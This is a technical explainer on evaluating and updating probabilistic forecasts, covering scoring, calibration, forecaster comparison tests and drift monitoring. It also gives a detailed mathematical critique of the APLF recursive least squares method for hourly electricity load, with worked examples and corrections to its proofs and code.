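Let V be the expected squared error around the stated mean. If the forecast states a variance v, its expected log score is ½ ln(2πv) + V/(2v). The derivative with respect to v is zero at v = V, where the score is ½ ln(2πV) + ½. Subtracting that minimum leaves the cost of stating the wrong variance:

½[ln(v/V) + V/v − 1]

The derivation requires only a finite V, not Gaussian errors. It also shows that understating the variance is worse than overstating it by the same factor.

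| Stated variance v | Cost in log score | Increase in V with the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| V/4 | 0.81 | 402% |
| V/2 | 0.15 | 36% |
| 0.8V | 0.01 | 3% |
| 2V | 0.10 | 21% |
| 4V | 0.32 | 89% |

The last column gives the rise in squared error that would worsen the score equally for a forecaster with the correct variance. Halving the variance is equivalent to a 36% rise. The 0.8V row is the plug-in variance at λ = 0.8, whose bias has little effect on the score. At λ = 0.2, the same bias would worsen the score by 1.20.

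### Calibration

A forecast is calibrated if events happen at the rates it predicts. For each quantile level q, let C(q) be the share of observations that fell below the predicted q-quantile. A calibration curve plots C(q) against q, and it lies on the diagonal when calibration is perfect. The calibration error is the average distance |C(q) − q| over the quantile levels, so an error of 0.07 means the predicted probabilities are off by seven percentage points on average.

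The probability integral transform (PIT) gives the same information for each observation. For a Gaussian forecast it is Φ(e/√v), the probability the forecast gave to values below the observed one. An observation of 110 under mean 100 and variance 25 has a PIT of 0.977. If the forecasts are calibrated, the PITs are evenly spread between 0 and 1. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) explains that a histogram of the PITs is U-shaped when the forecasts are too narrow, humped when they are too wide, and skewed when they are biased.

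A forecaster who predicts the long-run distribution of sales every week may be perfectly calibrated and still be no help in deciding next week's order. Proper scores reward sharpness as well as calibration, so they favor narrow forecasts that stay calibrated.

### How averages hide drift

A shop might state a standard deviation of 10 every week when the true figure is 5 in half the weeks and 12 in the other half. Its 95% intervals would cover nearly all sales in the first group of weeks and 90% in the second, so overall coverage would be almost exactly 95% even though the stated standard deviation is wrong every week.

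In this case other quantiles show the problem. The intervals are too wide on average at most levels, so the PIT histogram has a hump. Bias that changes direction is harder to spot. A one-level forecast with λ = 0.9 is 6 boxes too low when sales rise by 0.6 boxes a week, and 6 boxes too high when they fall at the same rate. If its errors otherwise have a standard deviation of 8, the average squared error is 64 + 36 = 100, which is the variance the e² update estimates.

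| Weeks | Coverage of 95% interval | Sales above the 90% quantile | Log-score cost of not knowing the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 100% | 1% | 0.32 |
| Volatile | 90% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Calm and volatile together | 95% | 7% | 0.18 |
| Sales rising | 95% | 20% | 0.22 |
| Sales falling | 95% | 1% | 0.22 |
| Rising and falling together | 95% | 10% | 0.22 |

For the seasonal product, a shop that stocks to the 90% quantile runs out twice as often as planned while sales rise and hardly ever while they fall, even though the overall figures look right at every quantile. These errors worsen the average log score, but that score has no target value, so the problem would show only in comparison with a better forecaster.

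Arnold and colleagues found that the PIT histogram of day-ahead wind gust forecasts for Schwerin, a German weather station, looked close to uniform over the whole test period. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at the end of 2011, so the opposite biases roughly cancelled in the histogram.

A rolling score, such as the average over the latest 50 observations, would show a change like this, and so would a fading score, which averages past scores with exponential weights. Both are noisy for rare events. Even with perfect forecasts, a 50-week window contains an average of 2.5 observations outside a 95% interval, and about one window in thirteen contains none. Rolling averages of e/√v and e²/v, which have targets of 0 and 1, use every observation and separate bias from a wrong variance.

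Regime-by-regime scores are better when the regimes are known in advance, such as weekdays, cold days or the rising half of the season. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, point out that knowing one forecast is better under some condition helps only if users can recognise that condition when they forecast. Sorting by outcome is misleading because even a perfect forecast will look too low among weeks picked because sales exceeded 115.

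### Comparing two forecasters

The usual test of whether one forecaster is better than another is the Diebold-Mariano test, published in 1995. It uses the difference between the two forecasters' scores on each observation. The test statistic is the average difference times the square root of the number of observations, divided by an estimate of the differences' long-run standard deviation, which allows for autocorrelation. The main condition is that the score differences are stationary, meaning that their mean and autocorrelations stay the same over time (*ForeComp*, 2026).

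When demand drifts, the forecaster that scores better in a test may not score better afterwards. Suppose a shop compares λ = 0.8 with λ = 0.95 for a product with stable demand and a noise variance of 100. The expected squared error is 8.5 a week lower with λ = 0.95, which has the longer memory. But if demand jumps once by 30 boxes, the jump adds about 6,700 less to the total squared error with λ = 0.8, enough to offset 15 years of its weekly disadvantage. The winner of a four-year test will probably depend on whether a jump occurred, and the significance level of the result doesn't measure how often the shop should expect one.

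Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, notes that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models. If the test favors one set of forecasts, that result applies to the whole method that produced them, including its forgetting factor λ and refitting schedule.

The Giacomini–White test of 2006 allows for non-stationary data. It tests whether information already available, such as last week's score difference, helps predict which forecaster will do better next, which suits a planner who may switch between the two. The test limits each forecaster to a fixed maximum window of past data, whereas exponential weights never reach zero. This matters little in practice because at λ = 0.95 observations more than 100 periods old carry only 0.6% of the weight. Henzi and Ziegel report a deeper objection from Zhu and Timmermann, that two methods almost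 never have equal conditional accuracy at every moment, so the hypothesis being tested is almost always false.

Another approach is to find the periods in which one forecaster was ahead. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) presents a scan test for this purpose and credits Giacomini and Rossi, whose 2010 fluctuation test had the same aim. For the shop with two values of λ, these periods are more relevant than an average over four years.

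### Tests that allow repeated looks

The 1995 Diebold–Mariano and 2006 Giacomini–White tests all assume that the sample size was fixed in advance, but an online forecaster produces a new score every period, and people check the results as they arrive. Choe and Ramdas simulated two equally good forecasters under conditions that met both tests' other assumptions. When they ran the tests at the 5% level after every observation, the chance of having falsely found a difference passed 5% after about 100 observations for Diebold–Mariano and about 1,000 for Giacomini–White, and it kept rising. Henzi and Ziegel found false rejection rates of up to 15% in a similar experiment.

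Sequentially valid tests avoid this by treating the evidence as the running value of a bet against the hypothesis. The value starts at 1, and each observation multiplies it by a factor whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that the value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone looks or when they stop.

Henzi and Ziegel built such a test for yes/no events. A shop could apply it to whether weekly sales exceed 110. A forecast with mean 100 and variance 25 gives this a probability of 2.3%, and one with the same mean and variance 100 gives it 15.9%. The hypothesis is that the narrow forecast is at least as good as the wide one. Under squared-error scoring, this is true if the true probability is at most 9.1%, halfway between the two. If the shop bets that the wide forecast is right, the evidence against the hypothesis is multiplied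 by 15.9/9.1 = 1.75 each week that sales exceed 110, and by 84.1/90.9 = 0.925 each week that they don't. If the wide forecast is right, the evidence typically takes about 130 weeks to reach 20.

The hypothesis is that one forecast is at least as good as the other in every period, so rejecting it shows only that the other was better at some point. Choe and Ramdas test the average score difference so far, which is usually what a planner wants to know. They draw a band around the running average that has a 95% chance of containing the true average at all times at once. The same method works for selected periods if the selection uses only past information. For example, the shop could compare its two values of λ only in the eight weeks after an error of three standard deviations, when the choice matters most.

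Forecasts made several steps ahead have overlapping results, so Choe and Ramdas split the record into interleaved series. Hourly forecasts made 24 hours ahead give 24 series, one for each hour of the day. The split weakens the test.

Henzi and Ziegel accept lower power so that they can test repeatedly as data arrive. The loss of power may be small when the difference between the forecasters is large. In a simulation by Choe and Ramdas, one forecaster pulled ahead after about 7,000 rounds, and the sequential tests detected this nearly as fast as the fixed-sample tests did.

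The band of Choe and Ramdas requires a limit on how far two scores can differ, and log scores of Gaussian forecasts have no such limit. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) handles a similar problem by capping the squared error, but a cap discards much of the difference between forecasters just after a break. CRPS is more convenient because, for any observation, the CRPS values of two forecasts differ by at most twice the area between their cumulative distribution functions, which anyone can calculate beforehand. In *Comparing tail forecasts*, Coelho (2026) constructs a band that needs only limits of this kind, announced before each observation. Coelho applies it to intervals, quantiles and expected losses in the tail, but the proof also covers CRPS differences.

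Coelho's main warning is that planners who care only about extremes have little data for comparing forecasters. When an observation falls inside both forecasters' intervals, their standard interval scores differ only by the difference in width, which always favours the narrower interval. Only misses can provide evidence against the narrower interval, so the effective sample size is the number of misses, or about six in 250 observations at the 97.5% level. With very few misses, the Diebold–Mariano test tends to favour the narrower forecast whether or not it is better. In a Gaussian simulation with 99% intervals and 250 observations, it did so in 12% of samples. Four years of weekly sales contain about four stockouts at a 98% service level, far too few to compare two variance estimates on stockouts alone. CRPS and the log score use all 208 weeks, but they mostly measure the middle of the distribution.

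Frazier and Poskitt give a sequential procedure for choosing between two forecasting methods when neither is the established one. Standard tests don't suit this choice because they are designed to check whether a new method beats an established one. The procedure keeps comparing the two methods' scores until one is far enough ahead, and Frazier and Poskitt prove that it stops in finite time. It covers methods that use exponential weights, so the candidates could be two values of λ.

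### Detecting a loss of calibration

Arnold and colleagues apply the betting idea to calibration. They estimate the shape of the PIT distribution from past forecasts and bet that the next PIT will follow it. If the forecasts are calibrated, they cannot expect to gain from the bet. At Schwerin, the evidence against calibration passed 10 million at the end of 2011, then fell almost to zero as the bias changed direction and the bets began to lose. The earlier peak still counts as a valid rejection of calibration, although a test made only at the end of the period would not have rejected it.

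Evidence against the Gaussian temperature forecasts for Helgoland built up in the first half of each year, when temperatures were often higher than forecast, but not in the second half. The forecasters had fitted separate models for April to September and October to March, a split that did not match the pattern of the errors.

Newer methods detect when calibration changes. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses a control chart for yes/no forecasts, which signals when there is enough accumulated evidence that adjusted probabilities would fit better. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, monitors the PITs of any forecast distribution and ignores miscalibration that stays constant. Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, using Gaussian forecasts from a neural network that was trained once. It raised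 false alarms in 3.8% of the streams. The average delay was 77 observations after an abrupt change, 189 after a gradual one, and 1,919 when the change at first affected only some of the inputs. ADWIN, an older detector that watches for changes in the average of a data stream, took 27, 27 and 115 observations in the same three cases, with fewer false alarms, but its error guarantee does not extend to unlimited monitoring.

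A delay of 77 observations is about three days of hourly load but a year and a half of weekly sales. By then a forecaster with a short memory has already adapted. In the earlier example of a 30-box jump with λ = 0.9, coverage was back above 95% within seven weeks. Farran's monitor may miss such a brief disturbance, since it needs a lasting shift in the PITs. It is better suited to forecasters with a long memory, or to faults that updating doesn't repair, such as a missing input. For sudden jumps in weekly sales, a rolling average of e/√v over a few weeks gives an earlier warning, but with more false alarms.

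## Hourly electricity load: updating a regression's mean and variance

Electricity load at 9 a.m. depends on the weather and on the load at 8 a.m., so a forecaster needs a regression instead of a single level. The regression multiplies each known input, or feature, by a coefficient and adds up the results. This gives the mean forecast u′η, where u is the vector of features and η is the vector of coefficients. The shop's one-level forecast is the simplest case, with one feature that always equals 1.

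Álvarez and colleagues' adaptive probabilistic load forecasting (APLF) method updates regressions of this kind after every observation. It sorts hours into 48 calendar types, one for each hour of a weekday and one for each hour of a weekend day or holiday. Each type has two regressions with their own coefficients and variances. One predicts the load from a constant and the load an hour earlier, with λ = 0.2. The other uses a constant and two indicators of unusual temperatures, with λ = 0.7. A 9 a.m. load on a weekday updates only the two regressions for that type, so their memory lengths of 1.25 and 3.3 observations correspond to 1.25 and 3.3 weekdays. APLF combines the two regressions into a forecast, as the next section explains.

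### From the likelihood to weighted least squares

The log-likelihood of a series of loads is the sum of the logarithms of the densities that the model gives them. To forget old loads, Álvarez and colleagues multiply the term from k observations ago by λᵏ. For a normal distribution with mean u′η and variance σ², the weighted log-likelihood is:

L = −γ ln(σ√(2π)) − S/(2σ²)

Here γ is the total weight, and S is the weighted sum of the squared residuals (y − u′η)², where y is the load.

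The coefficients appear only in S, and a smaller S gives a higher L for any σ, so the best coefficients minimise the weighted sum of squares. *A Tutorial on Linear Least Square Estimation* (2022) starts from that sum and gets the same coefficients, but without a likelihood it has no variance to estimate. Setting the derivative of L with respect to σ to zero gives σ² = S/γ, the weighted average of the squared residuals.

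Setting the derivatives of S to zero gives the linear equations Hη = q. The matrix H is the weighted sum of the products uu′, and the vector q is the weighted sum of yu. If H has an inverse, η = H⁻¹q.

Álvarez and colleagues argue that L is concave, meaning that its graph never curves upwards, because the normal density is log-concave. They conclude that zero derivatives must mark the maximum. But the density is log-concave in the observation and in the mean, not in σ. For example, with S/γ = 1 and leaving out a constant, L per unit of weight is −0.82 at σ = 2, −1.15 at σ = 3 and −1.42 at σ = 4. If L were concave, the middle value would be at least −1.12, the average of the other two. In general, L curves upwards in σ wherever σ² > 3S/γ.

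The conclusion is still right, because L is concave in different parameters. Let τ = 1/σ and θ = η/σ. Apart from a constant, each load contributes ln τ − ½(τy − u′θ)² times its weight. The logarithm is concave, and so is minus the square of a linear expression, so their weighted sum is concave. Every pair (η, σ) corresponds to exactly one pair (θ, τ), so L has a single peak, provided that H is invertible and the fit isn't perfect.

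### Updating the coefficients

When a load y arrives with features u, the three running totals change as follows:

- H becomes λH + uu′
- q becomes λq + yu
- γ becomes λγ + 1

A program could invert H after each observation, but a formula called the matrix inversion lemma avoids this. If A is a symmetric matrix with an inverse, the inverse of A + uu′ is A⁻¹ − A⁻¹uu′A⁻¹/(1 + u′A⁻¹u). Let P be the inverse of H, and let h = u′Pu, calculated with P as it stood before the new load. Using λH as A gives the update:

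P becomes (P − Puu′P/(λ + h))/λ

The update divides only by scalars. Entries of P are large for coefficients that recent data do little to determine. Dividing by λ raises the whole matrix because the old data have lost weight, and the subtraction lowers it for the combination of features just observed. If a feature stays at zero for a long time, only the division affects its entry, which keeps growing. This is a problem for the French load models.

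The new coefficients are the new P times (λq + yu). Since q = Hη for the old coefficients, λq equals the new H times η, minus uu′η. Substituting this leaves η plus the new P times ue, where e = y − u′η is the forecast error. The new P times u equals the old Pu divided by λ + h, so:

η becomes η + Pu × e/(λ + h)

The vector Pu determines how the correction is divided among the coefficients. Those that are poorly known and whose features are active move furthest.

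Let g = h/(λ + h). If the same features occurred again, the new mean would be closer to the load just observed by a share g of the error. The residual after updating, ε, is what remains:

ε = (1 − g)e = λe/(λ + h)

For a single level in the long run, g settles at 1−λ, which gives the shop's update of the mean.

### Updating the variance

To update σ², the recursion needs the new minimum of S without the old loads. Because S is quadratic and the old coefficients minimise it, moving them by d raises the old sum of squares by d′Hd. After the new load arrives, the sum of squares is therefore:

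λ(S + d′Hd) + (e − u′d)²

The coefficient update moves η by d = Pu × e/(λ + h). Since P is the inverse of H, d′Hd equals he²/(λ + h)². The last term is ε², which is λ²e²/(λ + h)². The new minimum is therefore:

λS + λhe²/(λ + h)² + λ²e²/(λ + h)² = λS + λe²/(λ + h)

The final term is exactly e times ε. It has two parts: ε² is the new load's own misfit, and the rest measures how much worse the new coefficients fit the older loads. Dividing by the new total weight gives the variance update:

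σ² becomes (λγσ² + eε)/(λγ + 1)

Álvarez and colleagues consider this recursion for the standard deviation their main technical novelty, because recursive least squares normally updates only the mean. When the only feature is a constant 1, the recursion reduces to Finch's weighted variance.

The result is a plug-in variance, and its bias grows with the number of coefficients, K. Each update multiplies the determinant of H by λᴷ/(1 − g). If the features keep varying in the same way, the determinant has no long-run trend, so the geometric average of 1 − g must be λᴷ. This average is 0.04 for the regression on the previous hour's load, which has two coefficients and λ = 0.2. The updated coefficients then reproduce almost every new load, so ε is tiny even when the forecast was poor. The variance was too small by a factor of λ for one level, and this factor becomes very roughly λᴷ for K coefficients.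 It is only a rough factor because the recursion averages (1 − g)e², not 1 − g alone. As in the shop example, using e² in place of eε corrects the average.

*Variational Orthogonal Random Features for Online Gaussian Processes* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach to a similar regression. It treats both the coefficients and the noise variance as uncertain, so its forecast follows a Student-t distribution. It applies its forgetting factor only to the statistics used to estimate the noise variance.

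### Two updates by hand

This example uses λ = 0.5 and a regression with a constant and an indicator that is 1 in cold hours and 0 in mild ones. APLF can start with no data by setting both coefficients and γ to 0 and P to the identity matrix I. The first observed load is 9 GW in a mild hour, and the second is 15.5 GW in a cold one.

| Quantity | First load | Second load |
|---|---|---|
| Features u | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
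| Load y | 9 | 15.5 |
| Mean forecast before the load | 0 | 6 |
| Forecast error e | 9 | 9.5 |
| h = u′Pu | 1 | 2.667 |
| Pu/(λ + h) | (0.667, 0) | (0.211, 0.632) |
| New coefficients η | (6, 0) | (8, 6) |
| Residual after updating ε | 3 | 1.5 |
| e times ε | 27 | 14.25 |
| Total weight γ | 1 | 1.5 |
| γσ² | 27 | 0.5 × 27 + 14.25 = 27.75 |
| New variance σ² | 27 | 18.5 |

After the first load, the diagonal entries of P are 0.667 and 2. The second entry has doubled because the mild hour gave no information about the effect of cold, so the second load changes the cold coefficient three times as much as the constant.

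A direct fit gives the same coefficients if it includes the starting values. Setting P to I is equivalent to adding the squares of the coefficients to the sum of squares, and each update multiplies this extra term by λ. After two updates, its weight is 0.25, and the coefficients η₁ and η₂ minimise:

0.5(9 − η₁)² + (15.5 − η₁ − η₂)² + 0.25(η₁² + η₂²)

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 1.75η₁ + η₂ = 20 and η₁ + 1.25η₂ = 15.5. The solution is η₁ = 8 and η₂ = 6, where the three terms are 0.5, 2.25 and 25. They add up to 27.75, as in the table.

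The starting term therefore accounts for 25 of the 27.75. The variance of 18.5 comes mostly from starting the coefficients at zero, so it is a poor measure of how much load varies.

### What Theorem 1 guarantees

One of the two ways of starting the recursion covered by Theorem 1 in the APLF paper is to collect some data, fit the regression directly, and calculate P, γ and σ² from that fit. The recursion then gives exactly the coefficients and variance that maximise the weighted likelihood.

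The theorem's only starting condition, that H has an inverse, is slightly too weak. With two coefficients and two loads, as in the example, H has an inverse, but the best fit passes through both points, with η = (9, 6.5) and a variance of zero. The likelihood then has no maximum, and the next forecast would show no uncertainty. A forecaster should start with several more observations than coefficients. Pinson, Han and Kazempour (2022), in *Regression Markets and Application to Energy Forecasting*, give 50 to 100 time points as usual practice. In APLF, collecting that many for each weekday type would take 10 to 20 weeks.

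The other way is to start with η = 0 and P = I, as in the worked example. The starting σ doesn't matter, because γ = 0 gives it no weight. In this case, Theorem 1 bounds the gap between the highest possible weighted log-likelihood and the one that the recursion reaches after n observations:

gap ≤ πM²‖η\*‖²λⁿ

Here η\* is the vector of best coefficients, ‖η\*‖² is the sum of their squares, and M is an upper limit on the densities that the best fit gives to the loads. The bound shrinks by a factor of λ with each observation.

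One line of the proof mistakenly omits the starting term, λⁿ times the sum of the squared coefficients, from γσ² and counts only the squared residuals. Including that term makes the true gap smaller, so the bound still holds, but it is loose. Near a smooth peak, a function falls with the square of the distance from it, so if the coefficients and variance are off by amounts proportional to λⁿ, the gap eventually shrinks like λ²ⁿ. For a single level of 10 GW with a standard deviation of 0.5 GW and λ = 0.7, taking M as the peak density, the bound after 20 observations is 0.16, while the actual gap is 0.007.

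Álvarez and colleagues start from P = I, which acts as a penalty on the coefficients that fades over time. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) includes this penalty explicitly in the sum being minimised, with a weight of λ raised to the number of observations. Álvarez and colleagues nevertheless contrast their start with adding a penalty, the usual remedy when H has no inverse, and say that this remedy can't give standard deviations.

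### How long the start matters

For a single level, the fading penalty has a share w = λⁿ/(γ + λⁿ) of the total weight after n observations. It pulls the mean towards zero by that share and adds w times the squared level to the variance. The table assumes that the loads so far have a weighted mean of 10 GW and a weighted standard deviation of 0.5 GW.

| Observations | Mean, λ = 0.7 | Standard deviation, λ = 0.7 | Mean, λ = 0.98 | Standard deviation, λ = 0.98 |
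|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.43 | 2.44 | 8.42 | 4.01 |
| 10 | 9.91 | 1.06 | 9.18 | 2.91 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 9.61 | 2.03 |
| 50 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 9.89 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 9.97 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 10.00 | 0.50 | 10.00 | 0.53 |

The variance takes longer to recover than the mean. At λ = 0.7, the starting values hardly matter after 20 observations. At λ = 0.98, the mean is within 1% of the right value after 100 observations, but the standard deviation is still about 50% too large. A weekend type gets only about two observations a week, so its intervals stay much too wide for nearly a year.

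Raising the starting P is a simple remedy. *Reference-Based Recursive Least-Squares Mitigation of Real Interference in Stereo Audio Recordings* (2026) includes a constant δ for this purpose, equivalent to starting with P = I/δ. With δ = 0.001, the penalty is a thousand times weaker. *Recursive Least Squares with Fading Regularization for Finite-Time Convergence without Persistent Excitation* (2025) lets the penalty vary over time by adding its latest change to the inverse of P at each step. A forecaster can then remove the penalty quickly while keeping a long memory for the data. This takes more computation, since a change in the penalty usually affects every coefficient at once and the one-division shortcut no longer works.

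The choice of units also matters when a regression includes the previous hour's load. Switching from GW to MW multiplies the squared residuals by a million but leaves the coefficient on the previous load unchanged, so the same starting matrix I then has almost no effect on the estimate of that coefficient.

The bound in Theorem 1 also does not apply directly to individual coefficients. Suppose λ = 0.7 and the first hour is cold, but all later ones are mild. The weight of the cold hour fades at the same rate as the starting penalty, so the estimated effect of cold stays 41% too small, however many mild hours follow. This error hardly changes the likelihood, because the cold hour has almost no weight left in it, but the next forecast for a cold hour will be wrong. *Turning Multipath into Positioning Information* (2026), a paper on locating radio transmitters, proves that the starting bias in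 the coefficients fades away, but only under persistent excitation, which requires every run of a fixed number of observations to contain enough variation in all the features.

Hours with unusual temperatures are rare, so APLF's weather regression often fails that condition. P then grows, so APLF resets it to I whenever the sum of its diagonal entries exceeds 10. In ordinary weather with λ = 0.7, this happens after every five observations. Each reset raises g from 34% back to 59%, whereas without resets g would settle at 30%. The reset keeps the current coefficients, so it doesn't pull the mean back to zero. But Theorem 1 assumes an uninterrupted recursion, so neither of its guarantees covers APLF with resets.

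### The order of the updates

The theorem calculates Pu/(λ + h) from the old P. The paper's algorithm listing updates P first and then uses the new P in the same formulas for σ and η.

Updating P first works if the other formulas change to match. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* updates P first, then adds the new P times ue to the coefficients without dividing by λ + h. Pinson and colleagues do the same with the inverse of P. The APLF listing uses the new P but still divides by λ + h, so it corrects for the new observation twice.

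The step still has the right direction, because the new P times u is proportional to the old Pu, and only its length changes. The new mean should move by g of the error but instead moves by g/(λ + g), which would be the right share if another load with the same features had arrived just before. For a single level in the long run, g = 1−λ and the two shares are equal, so a test on a long one-level series wouldn't reveal the mistake. In a regression with a constant, g never falls below 1−λ, so the listing's step is never too long. It is too short near the start, after each reset, and whenever the features are unusual. In the worked example, the listing gives coefficients of (6.8, 4.9) and a mean of 11.6 GW for a cold hour instead of 14.

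Álvarez's code for the paper, *Load forecasting IEEE TPWRS 2020*, uses the same order as the listing in both Matlab and Python, but its variance step is different. The Python version replaces eε with λ²e²/(λ + u′Pu)², calculated with the new P. With the old P, that expression would be ε², which leaves out the worse fit to older loads. The table compares all three versions. The last row uses 96%, the typical value of g for two coefficients.

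| Situation | Share of error corrected: theorem | Share of error corrected: listing and code | Variance term as a multiple of e²: theorem | Variance term: listing | Variance term: Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level, long run, λ = 0.7 | 30% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| First load after starting from P = I, ordinary weather, λ = 0.7 | 59% | 46% | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Unusual temperature after four ordinary loads from P = I, λ = 0.7 | 87% | 55% | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
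| Two coefficients, λ = 0.2 | 96% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The Matlab version places a bracket differently, so it divides the old variance by (λ + u′Pu)² as well. It agrees with the Python version for a single level in the long run, but otherwise changes the variance more slowly.

The shorter steps probably do the mean forecasts little harm. A regression with two coefficients and a memory of 1.25 observations is very noisy, so moving 83% of the way to each new load instead of 96% may even help. The variance matters more because the ε² version makes the intervals much too narrow at λ = 0.7, as in the shop example.

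The published results probably come from this code, since Álvarez reports that an example run on 400 buildings gives an average percentage error of 6.27%, and the paper has 6.3% for the same data. If they do come from this code, they are results for a method slightly different from the one in Theorem 1.

The later extension to several regions by Zaballa and colleagues uses the same order in its listing and also puts the squared residual in the theorem. They incorrectly state that the resulting variance maximises the weighted likelihood. For one level with λ = 0.5, a starting load of 10 GW and a new load of 20 GW, the weighted mean is 16.7 GW and the weighted sum of squares around it is 33.3 GW². The product eε equals this sum, but ε² is 11.1 GW².

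A program can avoid both mistakes by calculating e first, then updating P, and then adding the new P times ue to the coefficients. It can then find ε by subtracting the new mean from the load. The variance update can use e times ε, or e² to remove the plug-in bias, and doesn't involve P in either case.

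## Hourly electricity load: day-ahead forecasts and results on seven datasets

At 11 a.m. each day, APLF forecasts the 24 hourly loads from noon to 11 a.m. the next day. The noon forecast starts from the 11 a.m. load, which the operator already knows. The 1 p.m. forecast depends on the noon load, for which APLF has only a forecast mean and variance. APLF therefore forecasts one hour at a time, using the mean and variance of each forecast to compute the next.

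### Two branches for every hour

Each of the 48 calendar types has a load branch, which uses the previous hour's load, and a temperature branch, which uses a constant and two on/off indicators. The heat indicator is 1 if the temperature is above 80°F (27°C) and more than 20°F (11°C) above the average past temperature for that calendar type. The cold indicator is 1 if the temperature is below 20°F (−7°C) and more than 20°F below that average.

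In all other weather both indicators are 0, and the temperature branch gives an average of recent loads at that hour, with older loads counting less. It therefore treats a 30°F day and a 75°F day the same. With such a crude input, errors in the weather forecast matter only near the thresholds, so testing on recorded temperatures overstates APLF's accuracy less than it does for most methods.

In Álvarez's Python code, the average temperature stays at its starting value of 0°F because its P also starts at zero. As a result, the heat indicator switches on at 80°F whatever the usual temperature, and the cold indicator switches on only below −20°F. The Matlab version does not have this fault.

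### The hidden Markov model

Álvarez and colleagues use a hidden Markov model to justify combining the branches. *Probabilistic forecasting using Hidden Markov models* (Schimek, 2025) defines such a model by a chain of unseen states and a series of visible signals. Each state depends on the past only through the state before it, and each signal depends only on the current state. In APLF the unseen states are the future loads, which are hidden only until the meters record them, and the signals are the weather observations.

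Combining the two branches requires the probability of the weather given the load, but the temperature branch gives the probability of the load given the weather. Bayes' rule converts the second into the first by dividing by the prior distribution of the load. Álvarez and colleagues assume nothing is known about the load beforehand, so the prior is flat and the division has no effect. The forecast for an hour is then the product of the two branches' normal densities, rescaled to a total probability of 1.

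The product of two normal curves is another normal curve. Its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, is the sum of the two precisions.

### One hour with numbers

Let m and V be the mean and variance of the previous hour's forecast. If the load branch has constant a, coefficient b and variance σ², its mean for the next hour is a + bm and its variance is A = σ² + b²V. The second term carries forward the uncertainty about the previous hour. Let r and B be the mean and variance of the temperature branch. Theorem 2 of the APLF paper then gives the combined forecast:

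- mean: (B(a + bm) + Ar)/(A + B)
- variance: AB/(A + B)

Suppose the 11 a.m. load was 10 GW. For noon, the load branch has a = 1.2, b = 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3 GW, so its mean is 10.2 GW. The temperature branch has a mean of 10.6 GW and a standard deviation of 0.4 GW. Since the 11 a.m. load is known, V is 0, and the branches' variances are 0.09 and 0.16. The load branch gets a weight of 0.16/0.25, or 64%. The combined mean is 10.34 GW and the combined variance is 0.0576, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.24 GW.

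For 1 p.m., suppose a is 0.8, the temperature branch has a mean of 10.4 GW, and everything else stays the same. The load branch's mean is 0.8 + 0.9 × 10.34 = 10.11 GW. Its variance rises to 0.09 + 0.81 × 0.0576 = 0.137, so its weight falls to 54%. The combined forecast is 10.24 GW with a standard deviation of 0.27 GW. The table continues the example, keeping b and the branch variances constant all day.

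| Hours ahead | Standard deviation of load branch (GW) | Weight of load branch | Standard deviation of forecast (GW) | Effect of 1 GW more load at 11 a.m. (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 64% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 54% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 52% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 51% | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 0.39 | 51% | 0.28 | 0.00 |

By 5 p.m. the last observed load has almost no influence on the forecast. The forecast's standard deviation also stops growing after about three hours, because its variance can never exceed that of the temperature branch. With the load branch alone, the standard deviation would reach 0.69 GW after 24 hours.

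The latest observation stops affecting Schimek's household forecasts about as quickly. Within roughly three to five hours, most of them settle to the household's overall distribution of load. They are then the same for 3 a.m. and 7 p.m., because Schimek's model has no calendar inputs. APLF's forecasts settle to the recent pattern for each calendar type, so they keep their daily shape.

Álvarez's Matlab code carries forward the standard deviation where Theorem 2 has the variance, so the result depends on the units. In the example, the standard deviation for 1 p.m. should be 0.27 GW, but the Matlab formula gives 0.32 GW if the data are in gigawatts and 0.24 GW if they are in megawatts. The Python version correctly squares the standard deviation.

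### When the branches share their errors

The variance formula assumes that the two branches make independent errors. If each has a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives a standard deviation of √50, or 7.1, for their average. But if the two errors are always identical, averaging doesn't reduce them, and the true standard deviation is still 10. A nominal 95% interval then covers only 83% of loads. With a correlation of 0.5, the true standard deviation is 8.7 and the coverage is 89%.

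The same problem arises when a robot combines position estimates from several sensors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends covariance intersection when the correlation is unknown, and gives the formula for any number of dimensions. The method multiplies one estimate's precision by ω and the other's by 1 − ω, with ω between 0 and 1, then adds the results. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives an example with two estimates, each with variance 1. Treating them as independent gives a combined variance of 0.5, while covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 gives 1.

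In APLF, setting ω = 0.5 would leave the combined mean unchanged and double the variance. Choosing ω to minimize the variance would discard the less precise branch. Either choice is safe whatever the correlation, provided that each branch's own variance is correct.

APLF's two branches are likely to make similar errors because they predict the same load and learn from the same past loads. The flat prior makes this worse. In ordinary weather, the temperature branch gives only the recent average for that calendar type, which a forecaster would normally use as the prior. Dividing by that prior would cancel the temperature branch and leave only the load branch, raising the standard deviation at noon from 0.24 to 0.30 GW. Averaging the branches may still improve the mean, because the load branch learns from so few days that its coefficients are noisy, but the hidden Markov model doesn't justify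 the narrower interval.

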